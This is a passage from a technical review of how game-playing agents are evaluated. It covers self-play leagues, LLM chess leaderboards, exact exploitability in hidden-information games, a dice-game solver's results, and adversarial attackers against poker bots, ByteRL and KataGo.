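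Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that mostly plays copies of itself learns to beat strong players with similar habits, and the playoff has many such players. An agent that keeps meeting fixed opponents sees more varied play, which also prepares it for unfamiliar opponents. The training logs fit this explanation. Near the end of training, fixed opponents made up nearly 60% of A-plus's games, compared with about 30% for B-grpo and 3% for D. But Ananda Kumar did not test the explanation, for example by trying several different minimums, and has no such log for recipe A.

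Part of the result has a simpler explanation. A-plus's training pool included both the random player and the bot, so its agents had practised against them. No agent trained against the language models, which makes them a better test of play against unfamiliar opponents. A-plus's agents won 92.7% of 1,200 games against them, and A's won 85.2% of 2,000. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the games, but it could still come from chance in training, because Ananda Kumar used only one training seed.

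The playoff isn't a neutral measure of strength either. Nine of its 20 agents came from B-grpo, so every other agent's rank depended heavily on its results against these closely related agents.

All 20 agents and both language models scored higher against the hand-written bot than against the random player. Qwen3-30B, for example, won 74% of its games against the bot and exactly 50% against random play. In gin rummy, by contrast, an opponent that followed a few fixed rules was far stronger than one that played at random, so readers can't judge an opponent's strength from the label "rule-based" alone.

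Which agent ranked first also depended on how Ananda Kumar counted wins. In an earlier stage, 50 agents each played 500 games against every other agent. One agent from recipe A won 58.5% of its games, the highest share of any agent. But it ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten, because it won most of the games in only 38 of its 49 matchups. The agent that beat the most opponents, 47, won 57.0% of its games. The recipe A agent won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest, so its wide margins over some opponents made up for its losses to others. In the playoff, it came second by games won but lost to 11 of 19 opponents.

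Some of these results don't fit any ranking. Among the top 20 of the 50 agents, 15% of all possible trios beat one another in a circle. If a coin toss had decided each pairing, about 25% would have. Some of the circles are probably accidents, since 500 games can't reliably separate two agents of nearly equal strength. However, the lower-rated agent won by a clear statistical margin in 26 of the 190 pairings, and chance alone would produce at most about five such cases. Nash averaging is one way to score such a group, but Ananda Kumar advises publishing a rating, a record of opponents beaten and the results against outsiders, and stating which of them supports a headline claim.

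Among the 20 agents in the playoff, rank had almost no relationship to how well an agent did against the language models. The correlation was −0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. All of the agents had survived two rounds of selection, so they were fairly close in strength. A group with a wider range of ability would probably have shown a stronger relationship.

### Chess against a random player and an engine

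LLM Chess, the benchmark that Kolasani and colleagues described in 2025, began with only one opponent, which moved at random. According to *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, most models in 2024 lost by breaking the rules of the exchange, or played to the move limit because they couldn't win. In 2025, models trained to reason at length before answering did so well that Kolasani and colleagues called the test "saturated". The project then added Komodo Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable skill levels. Level 1 corresponds to a rating of about 250 on Chess.com, and each further level adds 125 points.

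OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, won 90% of its games against the random player and drew the rest, but its results against the engine gave it a rating of only about 758. On the same scale, the random player was rated −122, the average Chess.com player 611, and Magnus Carlsen, a world champion-level player, 2839. o3's score against the engine fell from 71.9% at level 5, rated 750, to 3.0% at level 10, rated 1375.

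Games against the random player would have given a poor estimate of this rating. Under the Elo formula, o3's 95% win rate gives it a rating of about 390, which is 511 points above the random player. At such high scores, a few draws change the estimate a lot.

Even the engine results don't fit a single rating well. The models always played Black, and with an adjustment for that, a player rated 758 should score about 46% against level 5. o3 scored far more, so it must have done worse than its rating predicts against the easier levels. One possible reason is timeouts, which can lose a game against even the weakest opponent. Kolasani and colleagues left out games with timeouts and similar errors against the random player but kept them against the engine.

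Failures to follow instructions affect the score in a similar way. A model loses if it gives three invalid replies or goes through ten exchanges without making a move. Among models that scored above zero against the random player, such failures ended 71.9% of games for ordinary models and 24.4% for reasoning models. The random player checkmated the ordinary models in only 2.8% of games, even though they did not play well. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, blundered on 31.3% of its moves.

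In another experiment, Kolasani and colleagues combined models with different strengths. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned well but had trouble following instructions, proposed replies. GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker player that follows instructions well, wrote the final one. No game then ended because of an invalid reply, and the combination won far more often than the reasoning models did alone. A model can therefore have a low win rate on this benchmark because it fails to submit its moves properly, even if it chooses good ones.

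The public leaderboard now measures instruction-following separately, by how much of the maximum game length a model completes without an interruption. It also fits one rating to a model's games against both opponents, and may leave that rating blank if the model has won every game.

The 2025 ratings are now out of date. In September 2025, Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess* that GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that by 27 May 2026, GPT-5.5 on its medium setting had taken the lead in LLM Chess with a rating of 1532, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1511. Gemini had already overtaken GPT-5, which was listed at 1087.

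A separate leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes models released up to November 2026. It uses a different chess website's scale from LLM Chess, so the two sets of ratings aren't comparable. The highest-rated language model is Gemini 4 Carbon on its medium setting, at 2243, but it has played only 13 games and its 95% interval runs from 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra has 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1867, both on their high settings, while o3 has 1334. The random player's rating is fixed at 400. None of the language models in *ChessArena* could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, but on this leaderboard its rating of 1628 is far below those of the leading models.

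GPT-5.5 ranks very differently on the two leaderboards. Its medium setting led LLM Chess in May, but on the other leaderboard that setting has a Lichess-scale rating of only 464 after 41 games. The interval is 348 to 580, so the rating is statistically indistinguishable from the random player's 400. The rules may explain part of the difference. LLM Chess lets a model ask for a list of legal moves, while the other leaderboard makes a model forfeit after its second illegal move. GPT-5.5's first attempt at a move was legal 97.6% of the time, or illegal about once every 40 moves.

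### Ladders of human-written programs

An agent may beat a single strong opponent because it happens to suit that opponent's style of play. A frozen human ladder is a better test. It is a large collection of programs that people wrote to win a competition, with the programs and their ratings kept fixed. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ladders from 12 games in an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University. They contain 1,920 archived programs in total, with between 44 and 323 for each game.

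In the AAArena benchmark, a language model reads the rules of a game, writes a program to play it and revises the program after studying replays. By default, the model can test its program in 128 small matches against opponents of its choice and 16 times against the whole ladder. Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place on six of the 12 ladders. On the other six, the best results among the seven models tested ranged from second place in the game Dorado to fifteenth in the game LOTA.

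A ladder can separate programs of very different strength. In Dorado, the seven models' programs finished anywhere from second to 156th. But a ladder also has a ceiling. In a game called Rollman, all seven models reached first place, so their ranks were the same even though their ratings ranged from 534 to 1010. The ratings may also understate some of the programs, since each run stopped when its program reached first place.

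Yang and colleagues also varied the opponents that one model, GLM-5.3, practiced against in three of the games. In all three, the model's final rating was lowest when it practiced against only the four strongest programs, lower even than when its opponents were chosen at random. The researchers suggest that repeated mismatches give a model less useful feedback than games against better-matched opponents, which would mean that the best opponents for grading a program may not be the best for improving it.

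A program's final score in AAArena is its highest rating from any test against the whole ladder. As with the gin rummy expert, the same opponents are used to select the version and to grade it, so the score is probably a little too high. A program can also reach first place without beating every other program, just as the Exploding Kittens agent with the most wins lost to 11 of its 49 opponents.

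First place doesn't show how close a program is to best play, because nobody knows how good the best human entry is. The archived programs also can't adapt to a newcomer. An opponent trained to attack the newcomer might find weaknesses that no contestant had a reason to look for.

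## Games with exact solutions

If a game is small enough, an exact solver can compute the result of best play from every position. Researchers can then measure how far an agent is from perfect play and compare its win rate with the errors it makes.

When both players can see everything, the solver works backwards from finished games, whose results are known. One move earlier, the player to move wins if any move leads to a win, and otherwise draws if any move leads to a draw. The solver repeats this step until it reaches the starting position. It has to compute the result of every position along the way, which is feasible in Connect Four but not in chess, with its roughly 10⁵⁰ positions.

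### How close a strong agent comes to solving a game

In *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games*, Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling (2021) trained an AlphaZero agent on a small version of Chinese checkers. Each player has three pieces on a four-by-four grid and tries to get them all to the opposite corner, moving a piece one step or hopping it over other pieces. The game has about 309,000 legal positions, and solving it shows that the first player can always win.

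Three tests were based on the standard senses in which a game can be solved. The easiest required only the correct result from the starting position, so the agent played itself. A harder test required a strategy that gets this result against any opponent. It followed the agent's moves through every possible sequence of replies and counted how many of these lines the agent won. The hardest test required the best move in every legal position, including positions that the agent's own play would avoid.

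By the 12th of 50 rounds of training, the first player won every self-play game, which is the correct result. Against all possible replies, the agent won 95.5% of lines of play after 10 rounds and 98.0% after 20, then stayed at about 97.5%. The self-play results were therefore perfect even though a prepared opponent could still beat the agent.

The 98% figure is also less impressive given that the same search program won 88.6% of lines with an untrained network, presumably because search alone finds many of the wins in such a small game. The share of lines won is also not a win rate against any real opponent, since it counts likely and unlikely replies equally.

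The agent chose the best move almost every time in positions that could arise from its own play, and less often across all legal positions, so most of its errors did little harm. Ahmad and colleagues ask whether it would be fairer to count only lines in which the opponent also plays optimally, since self-play teaches an agent to expect sensible replies. That would exclude few failures in this game, because the second player is losing from the start and none of its moves counts as a mistake until the agent makes one.

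### Exact exploitability when information is hidden

Working backwards one position at a time fails when players can't see everything. Suppose an agent hides a coin, heads up 70% of the time, and its opponent guesses which side is up, winning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. A solver that valued the two positions separately would have the opponent guess correctly every time. A real opponent can't tell the positions apart, so it must guess the same way in both, and guessing heads earns it 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. The solver therefore has to group positions that look the same to a player into one information state and weight each by its probability.

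In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) computed exploitability exactly for five games far larger than those in most earlier studies. They count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and define exploitability as the average result of a best response that plays half its games in each seat. Against an agent with exploitability e, the best response has a win rate of (1 + e) ÷ 2, so their exploitability values are twice as large as they would be on the win-rate scale used earlier.

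To compute exploitability, the program fixes the agent's policy and looks for the opponent's best response in one seat. The only unknown probabilities are then those of the opponent's moves. For each sequence of moves and observations the opponent could have, the program takes every complete game that fits the sequence, multiplies the opponent's result by the game's known probabilities, and adds up the products. Starting from the opponent's last decisions, it picks the move with the highest total in each information state. It then works back to the start of the game, calculating the total for each earlier move by adding the best totals for everything the opponent might observe next. The final total is the exact average result of a best response in that seat. The program does the same for the other seat.

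The difficulty is the size of the games. Listing sequences of moves takes about a thousandth of the space of the full game tree, but the table of results for every pair of sequences is still too large to store. The program recreates the table's entries as needed and divides the work among processors by the opening moves. It found a best response in 11 to 47 seconds on a 24-core machine. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such games, ran out of memory on all five games.

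| Game | States | Information states | First player's average result under best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |
| Dark Hex (three by three) | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex (three by three) | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |

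In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, players can't see each other's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again, except in the abrupt versions, where the player loses the turn. With best play, the first player wins every game of Dark Hex but only about 69% of games in the abrupt version.

Rudolph and colleagues used these games to test the common belief that general-purpose policy gradient methods, such as PPO, would fail in games with hidden information. These methods adjust a policy in small steps to favour moves that turned out well. Many researchers expected them to fail because each change in one player's policy changes what is best for the other, so the two policies can keep cycling without settling. They preferred methods based on game theory.

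The study compared three general-purpose methods (PPO, PPG and MMD) with four specialised ones. NFSP repeatedly learns a best response to the average of its earlier policies. PSRO learns best responses to an equilibrium mixture of earlier policies. ESCHER reduces regret separately in each information state. R-NaD is a policy gradient method with changes meant to stop the circling. For each method in each game, the researchers tried 50 settings with three training seeds each, then retrained the best five with ten new seeds to keep lucky early runs from inflating the final scores. The experiments took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

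PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly level. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER did badly in every game and PSRO in most, although some PSRO runs found an equilibrium in Dark Hex.

Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking. In Liar's Dice, PPO's average result was 0.49 against PSRO and 0.09 against NFSP, or win rates of about 75% and 55%. Rudolph and colleagues blame the mistaken belief partly on the lack of shared opponents, which made results from different papers impossible to compare, and partly on poor tuning of the general-purpose methods. They also blame the small size of the games in which researchers had measured exploitability exactly. Of the 24 earlier papers they list, 21 used Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. An agent can visit each of those states many times and learn it precisely.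 In a large game, it must play well in situations it has never seen. Samuel Sokota, one of Rudolph's co-authors, says in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that researchers "hadn't done the engineering work required to rigorously evaluate the algorithms".

The ranking is less certain than the measurements. Four of the five games are similar, and Rudolph and colleagues tested only one method from each family of game-theory methods, although dozens of variants exist. They had predicted the outcome and tuned the methods they expected to lose. To guard against bias, they used existing code where they could and published every run. All the methods still seemed to be improving when training stopped at 10 million steps, so longer training might change the order.

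The score between two matched players can be close to a game's true value even when their policies are easy to exploit. In Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the same study ran 512 rounds of fictitious play, the exact procedure on which NFSP is based. When the two resulting policies played each other, the first player's average result was 0.543, close to the true value of 0.550. But their exploitability was 0.287, so a best response would have a win rate of about 64% against them. Policies from another procedure, discounted CFR, scored 0.550 with an exploitability of only 0.0004.

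If a strategy's win rate against a random player is computed exactly and equals 100%, the strategy beats every opponent. A random player follows every legal line with some probability, so a single losing line would bring the rate below 100%. Rudolph and colleagues found a fixed strategy for the first player in Dark Hex and computed that it has this perfect win rate. Winning every game in a sample would not prove that the strategy beats every opponent.

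### A small dice game with known answers

Rob McCormack, an independent researcher, designed the Philosopher's Stone Dice Game and publishes its results on a website called PSDG. Dice rolls set up the game, and after that nothing is random.

According to PSDG's *Rules in brief*, the players take turns choosing from six dice until each has three. A player who takes a die keeps its top number but chooses which side faces the players. Each player then gives one die to the other, and the rules sometimes dictate which. A die scores a point if its top is a 6 or matches the number on its owner's red die. The players then tip each die forward so the side facing them becomes the top, and score again. If the scores are level, up to three changes to the red dice break the tie.

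The choice of side means that the numbers on top are only part of the state. Suppose a player's red die shows 2 and another of their dice has 5 on top. That second die will score a point in the second round if its 6 faces the players, but nothing if its 1 does. The best move may differ between these two positions, even though the tops are the same. The sides are visible to both players, but a program that records only the tops will choose in the same way in both positions, however much it trains on that record.

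PSDG's *Optimal A vs random legal B (baseline)* describes 10,000 games in which the solver moved first against a player who chose legal moves at random. The solver won 9,965, drew 31 and lost 4. The game's exact values show how many of these wins came from the random player's mistakes. With best play on both sides, the solver would have won 8,289 games, drawn 1,698 and lost 13, so the random player gave up 1,667 draws and nine wins. All four of the solver's losses came from openings that the second player could always win.

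A test in PSDG's *FAQ* replaced the random player with one that turns a 6 towards the players whenever it can. The solver won 454 of 500 games, drew 42 and lost 4. Best play would have given the opponent 24 wins and 99 draws, which is 20 more wins and 57 more draws than it got. The other 377 openings were already lost for the opponent. The solver's 454 wins alone would not show which losses the opponent could have avoided.

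### What it costs to freeze a plan

McCormack's main experiment tests what happens when the opponent doesn't play as the solver expected. The solver first works out a complete line of best play for both sides, including the die it will give away. The opponent then departs from that line on the last pick. The solver either keeps its planned gift, which this section calls a frozen plan, or recomputes the gift for the dice actually on the table. The experiment used 5,000 openings, and PSDG's *Philosopher's Stone Dice Game* also gives the result of best play by both sides on the same openings.

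| Solver's gift | Timing of the exchange | Opponent's wins | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Opponent sees the solver's gift before choosing | 427 | 8.5 |
| Frozen | Both choose at once | 347 | 6.9 |
| Recomputed | Either | 287 | 5.7 |
| Best play by both sides | – | 399 | 8.0 |

PSDG's *Blunder wins (worked example)* follows one opening through these choices. The opponent's red die shows 3, and the last die on the board has 1 on top. In the solver's predicted line, the opponent turns the last die's 2 towards the players, and the solver wins 1–0. If the opponent turns the 3 towards them instead, the last die matches the red die after the dice tip forward. The solver then loses on the tiebreak at 1–1 if it keeps its frozen gift, but wins if it recomputes the gift.

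The solver can force a win in this opening, so every last pick loses against correct play and has a regret of zero, including the one McCormack calls a blunder. At least some of the "errors" in the experiment are therefore only moves that the solver did not predict.

Under Ahmad and colleagues' definition, a strategy that solves a game must have a reply to everything the opponent might do. A frozen plan is suited to only one expected game, so the results do not show that perfect play can lose to worse play from a position it should win or draw. McCormack makes much the same distinction in the FAQ and presents the frozen plan as a deliberate comparison rather than a description of how people deploy programs.

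The solver's losses with a recomputed gift support this reading. Of the 287 losses, 284 came from openings that the second player could always win. In the other three, the solver rated the opening as a win for the first player, but its expected line differed from a fresh calculation made at the opponent's last pick. McCormack lists this inconsistency as a known fault. It affects only three of the 5,000 openings, but it shows that even a solver described as exact needs checking.

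Freezing the gift clearly makes the solver lose more often. When the opponent could see the gift first, the solver lost 427 games with a frozen plan and 287 with a recomputed one. The difference of 140 is more than five standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance), even if the two runs are treated as independent. PSDG's *Fixed-board blunder enumeration* gives more direct evidence because it compares both plans after every possible last pick in 2,000 openings. The frozen plan did worse after about 5% of the unexpected picks, and about 13% of openings had at least one such pick. Two agents that both "use the solver's moves" can therefore get quite different results, depending on what they are allowed to recompute during play.

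### Claims the dice results do not support

McCormack also claims that freezing a plan lets a weaker opponent win more often than an optimal one would. The evidence is the 427 wins against the frozen plan, 28 more than the 399 under best play. These are exact counts for 5,000 openings, but the excess may not appear in other openings. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

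√(5,000 × 0.0854 × 0.9146 + 5,000 × 0.0798 × 0.9202) ≈ 27.5 games,

so the excess is only about one standard error. The runs share the same openings, however, so a better test would look only at those where the opponent won one run but not the other. If there were 100 of these, the excess of 28 would be 2.8 standard errors. If there were 400, it would be 1.4. The totals alone can't distinguish these cases, so the claim needs the paired results.

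In the other frozen run, both players chose their gifts at once, and the opponent won 347 games, 52 fewer than under best play. McCormack writes in the project summary that "only the static rows show B winning more often than that baseline", where "static" means frozen and B is the opponent, but this is wrong for the run with 347 wins. That run may also be the fairer comparison, since the baseline appears to use the official rules, under which the players exchange at once. In the run with 427 wins, the opponent had the extra advantage of seeing the solver's gift.

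A larger problem is that the second player could force a win in only 13 of the 10,000 openings (0.13%) in the test against a random player, but in 399 of the 5,000 (8%) in the main experiment. Both sets of openings use six dice, and the seeds of the smaller set (42 to 5041) all fall within the range of the larger one (42 to 10041). If each seed gave the same opening in both sets, the larger set would contain at least 399 openings in which the second player could force a win, not 13.

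McCormack warns that a seed may produce different openings in different test programs. That explains why individual openings differ, but not why the second player's share of wins is about 60 times as large in one suite as in the other, since two large random samples of the same game should have similar shares. The programs must generate the openings differently or value them differently. PSDG's *YouTube demo & tutorial* explains that the 5,000-game suite draws the two players' red dice separately. A different procedure in the other test could contribute to the gap, but this is only a guess. *PSDG*, McCormack's introduction to the public code repository, describes a Python solver and its benchmark files but gives no cause for the gap. The repository does not include the program behind the 10,000 games.

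The share of openings that are wins for the second player varies even within the main suite. Of the first 500 openings, 24 are wins for the second player, while 8% would be 40. A gap that large would be fairly unusual if the openings were independent random draws.

The solver lost four of 10,000 games against a random player and 427 of 5,000 with a frozen plan. Far more of the openings in the second test were already lost for the solver, which could account for much of the difference. Until someone finds the cause of this mismatch, the two suites cannot be compared, so the results don't show that the random-player test missed a serious weakness. The mismatch illustrates McCormack's warning on PSDG that wins against weak baselines can mislead "without pinned state and protocol".

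## Opponents trained to find an agent's weaknesses

Games such as chess and Go have too many positions for anyone to compute an agent's exploitability exactly. Researchers can instead look for an opponent that beats one particular agent. They freeze the agent, so that it stops learning, and train a second program, the attacker, only to beat it. For the attacker, the frozen agent is another part of the game, like dice in a dice game, so ordinary learning methods can handle the task. The attacker's best policy is the best response to the frozen agent.

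Training rarely finds the best response to an agent, but an imperfect attacker's win rate still puts a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, as any opponent's does. If each side takes each seat equally often, an attacker that wins 90% of its games shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 0.4, though luck can affect the win rate measured over a limited number of games.

The test also works in no-press Diplomacy, the version of the seven-player game without negotiation. One attacker plays against six copies of the frozen agent. Equally good players would average a seventh of the points, or 14.3%, so a score reliably above that shows a lone opponent can exploit the agent. It doesn't show what would happen if several opponents changed their play together.

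### Local best response in poker

An early version of the method, called local best response, needed no training. Lisý and Bowling (2016) used it in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* to attack programs that play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

The attacker tracks how likely the frozen program is to hold each possible pair of cards. Each time the program acts, the attacker looks up how often the program would act that way with each pair and updates the probabilities. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally likely at first, and the program always bets with a strong hand and bets a quarter of the time with a weak one. After a bet, the chance of a strong hand is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80%.

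The attacker then values each possible bet as if nobody would bet again in that hand:

value = f × pot + (1 − f) × [p × (pot + b) − (1 − p) × (c + b)]

Here f is the probability that the opponent folds, p is the attacker's chance of winning if the opponent doesn't fold, c is the number of chips the attacker must add to stay in, and b is the size of the bet beyond c. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and c is 0. If a bet of 100 makes the opponent fold half the time and leaves the attacker a 30% chance of winning otherwise, it is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 45 chips. If the attacker would win 40% of the time without betting, checking is worth 40 chips, so the attacker bets.

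Lisý and Bowling measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced opening bets. In a 2016 computer poker competition, the one-on-one matches between the top three programs were all decided by less than 24 of these units per hand. Local best response won 4,020 per hand from the second-placed program, Slumbot, and 3,302 from the third-placed, Act1. Both programs would have lost only 750 per hand by always folding. Slumbot lost more to local best response than Act1 did, even though it had beaten Act1 in the competition.

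These figures depend heavily on what the researchers allowed the attacker to do. Against Slumbot, it won 522 per hand when it could only fold or call, 763 when it could also use 56 bet sizes throughout the hand, and 3,763 when it could use those sizes only in the last two of the four betting rounds. The attacker looks just one action ahead, so when it can bet early, it often bets too much before the later cards have appeared. All of these results are valid lower bounds on how much Slumbot can lose, but the smaller ones alone would have greatly understated its possible losses.

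### Approximate best response

Local best response relies on a guess that suits poker, namely that the betting will stop. Timbers and colleagues replaced this guess with a neural network that learns to predict results, which makes the method usable in many two-player games. Their approximate best response chooses each move in four steps:

1. It draws a possible version of the hidden information, such as the opponent's cards, with the probabilities implied by the frozen agent's earlier moves.
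2. It simulates play from there. The attacker's moves come from a tree search that favours promising and little-explored moves, and the opponent's moves come from the frozen agent's policy.
3. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the result. The search adds this estimate to the averages for the moves that led there.
4. After many simulations, the attacker picks a move according to how often the search tried each one.

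Training then adjusts the network to predict both the game results and the moves selected by the search, so later searches start from better estimates.

Timbers and colleagues tested the method in games where they knew how much an exact best response would win. Against a random player, the attacker won at least 95% of that amount in most games and 90% in limit hold'em. Against policies produced by a few rounds of an equilibrium-solving procedure, it won between 94.9% and 99.9%.

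The attack takes a lot of compute. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues could compute an exact best response in 30 microseconds, while their attack took 150 seconds, so the attack makes sense only where an exact calculation is infeasible. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a poker benchmark, describes both local best response and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, an alternative that takes less compute. It searches for game situations that an agent handles badly, without training an attacker.

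Timbers and colleagues also tested their idea of judging an agent by how much training an attacker needs to beat it. In Leduc poker, a player that always folds and a partly solved equilibrium policy have almost the same exploitability, 1.00 and 1.01, but the equilibrium policy was harder for the attacker to learn to beat.

### ByteRL and a search agent of similar strength

*Legends of Code and Magic* is a card game that researchers created for AI competitions. The computer generates a new pool of 120 cards for every game. Each player drafts a deck of 30 cards from the pool, and the players then use their decks to battle each other. ByteRL, a neural network that chooses its moves without searching ahead, won both tracks of the 2022 competition.

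In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) attacked ByteRL in two stages. They first recorded about 125,000 matches between two copies of ByteRL and trained a small network to imitate its moves. Although the imitator had no memory of earlier turns, it won 42.4% of its games against ByteRL. They then improved the imitator by reinforcement learning, with a frozen ByteRL as its only opponent. To make the task easier, they limited the number of card pools and had ByteRL draft the attacker's deck as well as its own. The table shows the attacker's average win rate over five training runs.

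| Card pools | Attacker that began as the imitator (%) | Attacker trained from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90.4 | 81.2 |
| 64 | 82.2 | 78.0 |
| 128 | 80.3 | 81.2 |
| 256 | 80.1 | 72.0 |
| 512 | 73.4 | 53.3 |
| 1,024 | 54.2 | 41.8 |

ByteRL is the same program in every row, so the fall from 90.4% to 54.2% reflects how much the attacker had to learn. A true best response could follow a separate plan for each pool, so it would do at least as well as this attacker on these 32 pools. If the pools are a fair sample of what the game generates, 90.4% is the better guide to how exploitable ByteRL is in battles with these drafted decks. The 54.2% figure is more useful for estimating what an attacker with this amount of training can achieve when the cards vary widely. The researchers stopped a run once its recent win rate passed 75%, so some of the figures might have been higher with more training.

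In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) repeated the attack on 32 pools and got almost the same result, 90.1%. Rubin then attacked two versions of a new agent that searches before it moves. This agent samples possible hands and decks for its opponent, plans several complete turns, and tries each plan against a likely reply in every sample. It plays the plan with the best average result. Within each sample it treats the hidden cards as known, a shortcut that can in theory lead to wrong moves.

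| Defender | Win rate against ByteRL (%) | Attacker's win rate, average of last five tests (%) | Attacker's best test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50 | 90.1 | 97.0 |
| Search agent, 16 samples | 50.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 |
| Search agent, 64 samples | 56.6 | 69.3 | 74.5 |

ByteRL and the first search agent look equally good when they play each other, with a win rate of 50.5%. Against the trained attackers, they are 28 points apart. The lower bound on exploitability is 0.40 for ByteRL and 0.12 for the search agent.

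The match between them could hide this gap because neither agent had trained to find the other's mistakes. An attacker that plays thousands of games against ByteRL can learn which situations ByteRL's network misjudges and steer later games towards them. The search agent uses the actual rules to work out the consequences of its plans, so it may reject a bad move that its network alone would have chosen. Rubin credits the search for the agent's greater resistance. This is plausible, but none of the attacks tested it directly by targeting the agent's network with the search switched off.

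The comparison is also less even than it looks in the table, because the two tests used different versions of the search agent. The version that scored 50.5% used 64 samples and treated all available cards as equally likely to be in its opponent's deck. The version that faced the attacker used 16 samples but knew the opponent's exact deck list. In Rubin's other tests, knowing the list raised the search agent's win rate against ByteRL to 59.6%, so the version under attack was probably somewhat stronger than ByteRL, and part of the 28 points may come from the extra information.

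Rubin ran only one attack per defender, so luck in training could account for some of the differences. In particular, we can't tell from the results whether using more samples makes the agent easier to exploit. The tests cover only the battle phase, with decks that ByteRL drafted for both players. Rubin also did not attack the version that narrowly beat ByteRL under the official time limit. The 61.9% figure comes from one kind of attacker, and a better one might narrow the gap.

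### The circular-group attack on KataGo

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first successful attack exploited when KataGo passed and how the game was scored. They then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker.

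The attacker could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but couldn't read its weights. The attacker's own network started out random, so it would have lost every game to the full program and learned very little. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo, moved on to later versions as it improved, and then let KataGo search more deeply. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

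The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues judge KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

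The attacker is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. Such cycles are usually rarer among the strongest players, but this one includes a program that plays far above any human. Wins over professionals would not have revealed the flaw, however many there were, because professionals had no reason to play the way the attacker does.

### Defences and new attacks

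In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with circular groups to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and its win rate rose to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, each against attackers trained to beat it. The first was KataGo's own extra training, which by then included more circular positions. The second was nine rounds of training the defender against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the new defender. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combines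 information from neighbouring points, which its developer had suggested might be why it misjudges large rings.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circular group | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Circular group, final attacker | 65,536 | 42 |
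| After nine rounds | Circular group, separate attacker | 512 | 81 |
| After nine rounds | Circular group, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Circular group | 65,536 | 78 |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks all use circular groups, with differences in shape that matter little to a human defender. The transformer's losses show that convolution can't be the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its weaknesses.

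Tseng and colleagues found that every defence failed against an attacker trained for it, but the defences made attacks harder. The nine-round defender beat all eight earlier attackers, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. The separate attacker's win rate against this defender dropped from 81% to 4% when the defender searched eight times as much.

A later design combines convolutional and transformer networks. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested it in 720 games that began with a circular group already on the board. The original attacker won 23.9% of them, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network. This is a clear improvement, but the researchers didn't train a new attacker against their design. The pure transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original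 attacker at 512 visits, but 78% to a retrained one at a much higher setting. The transformer's games didn't begin with a circular group, so the two tests aren't directly comparable, but they show why resistance to an old attacker is weak evidence of resistance to a new one.

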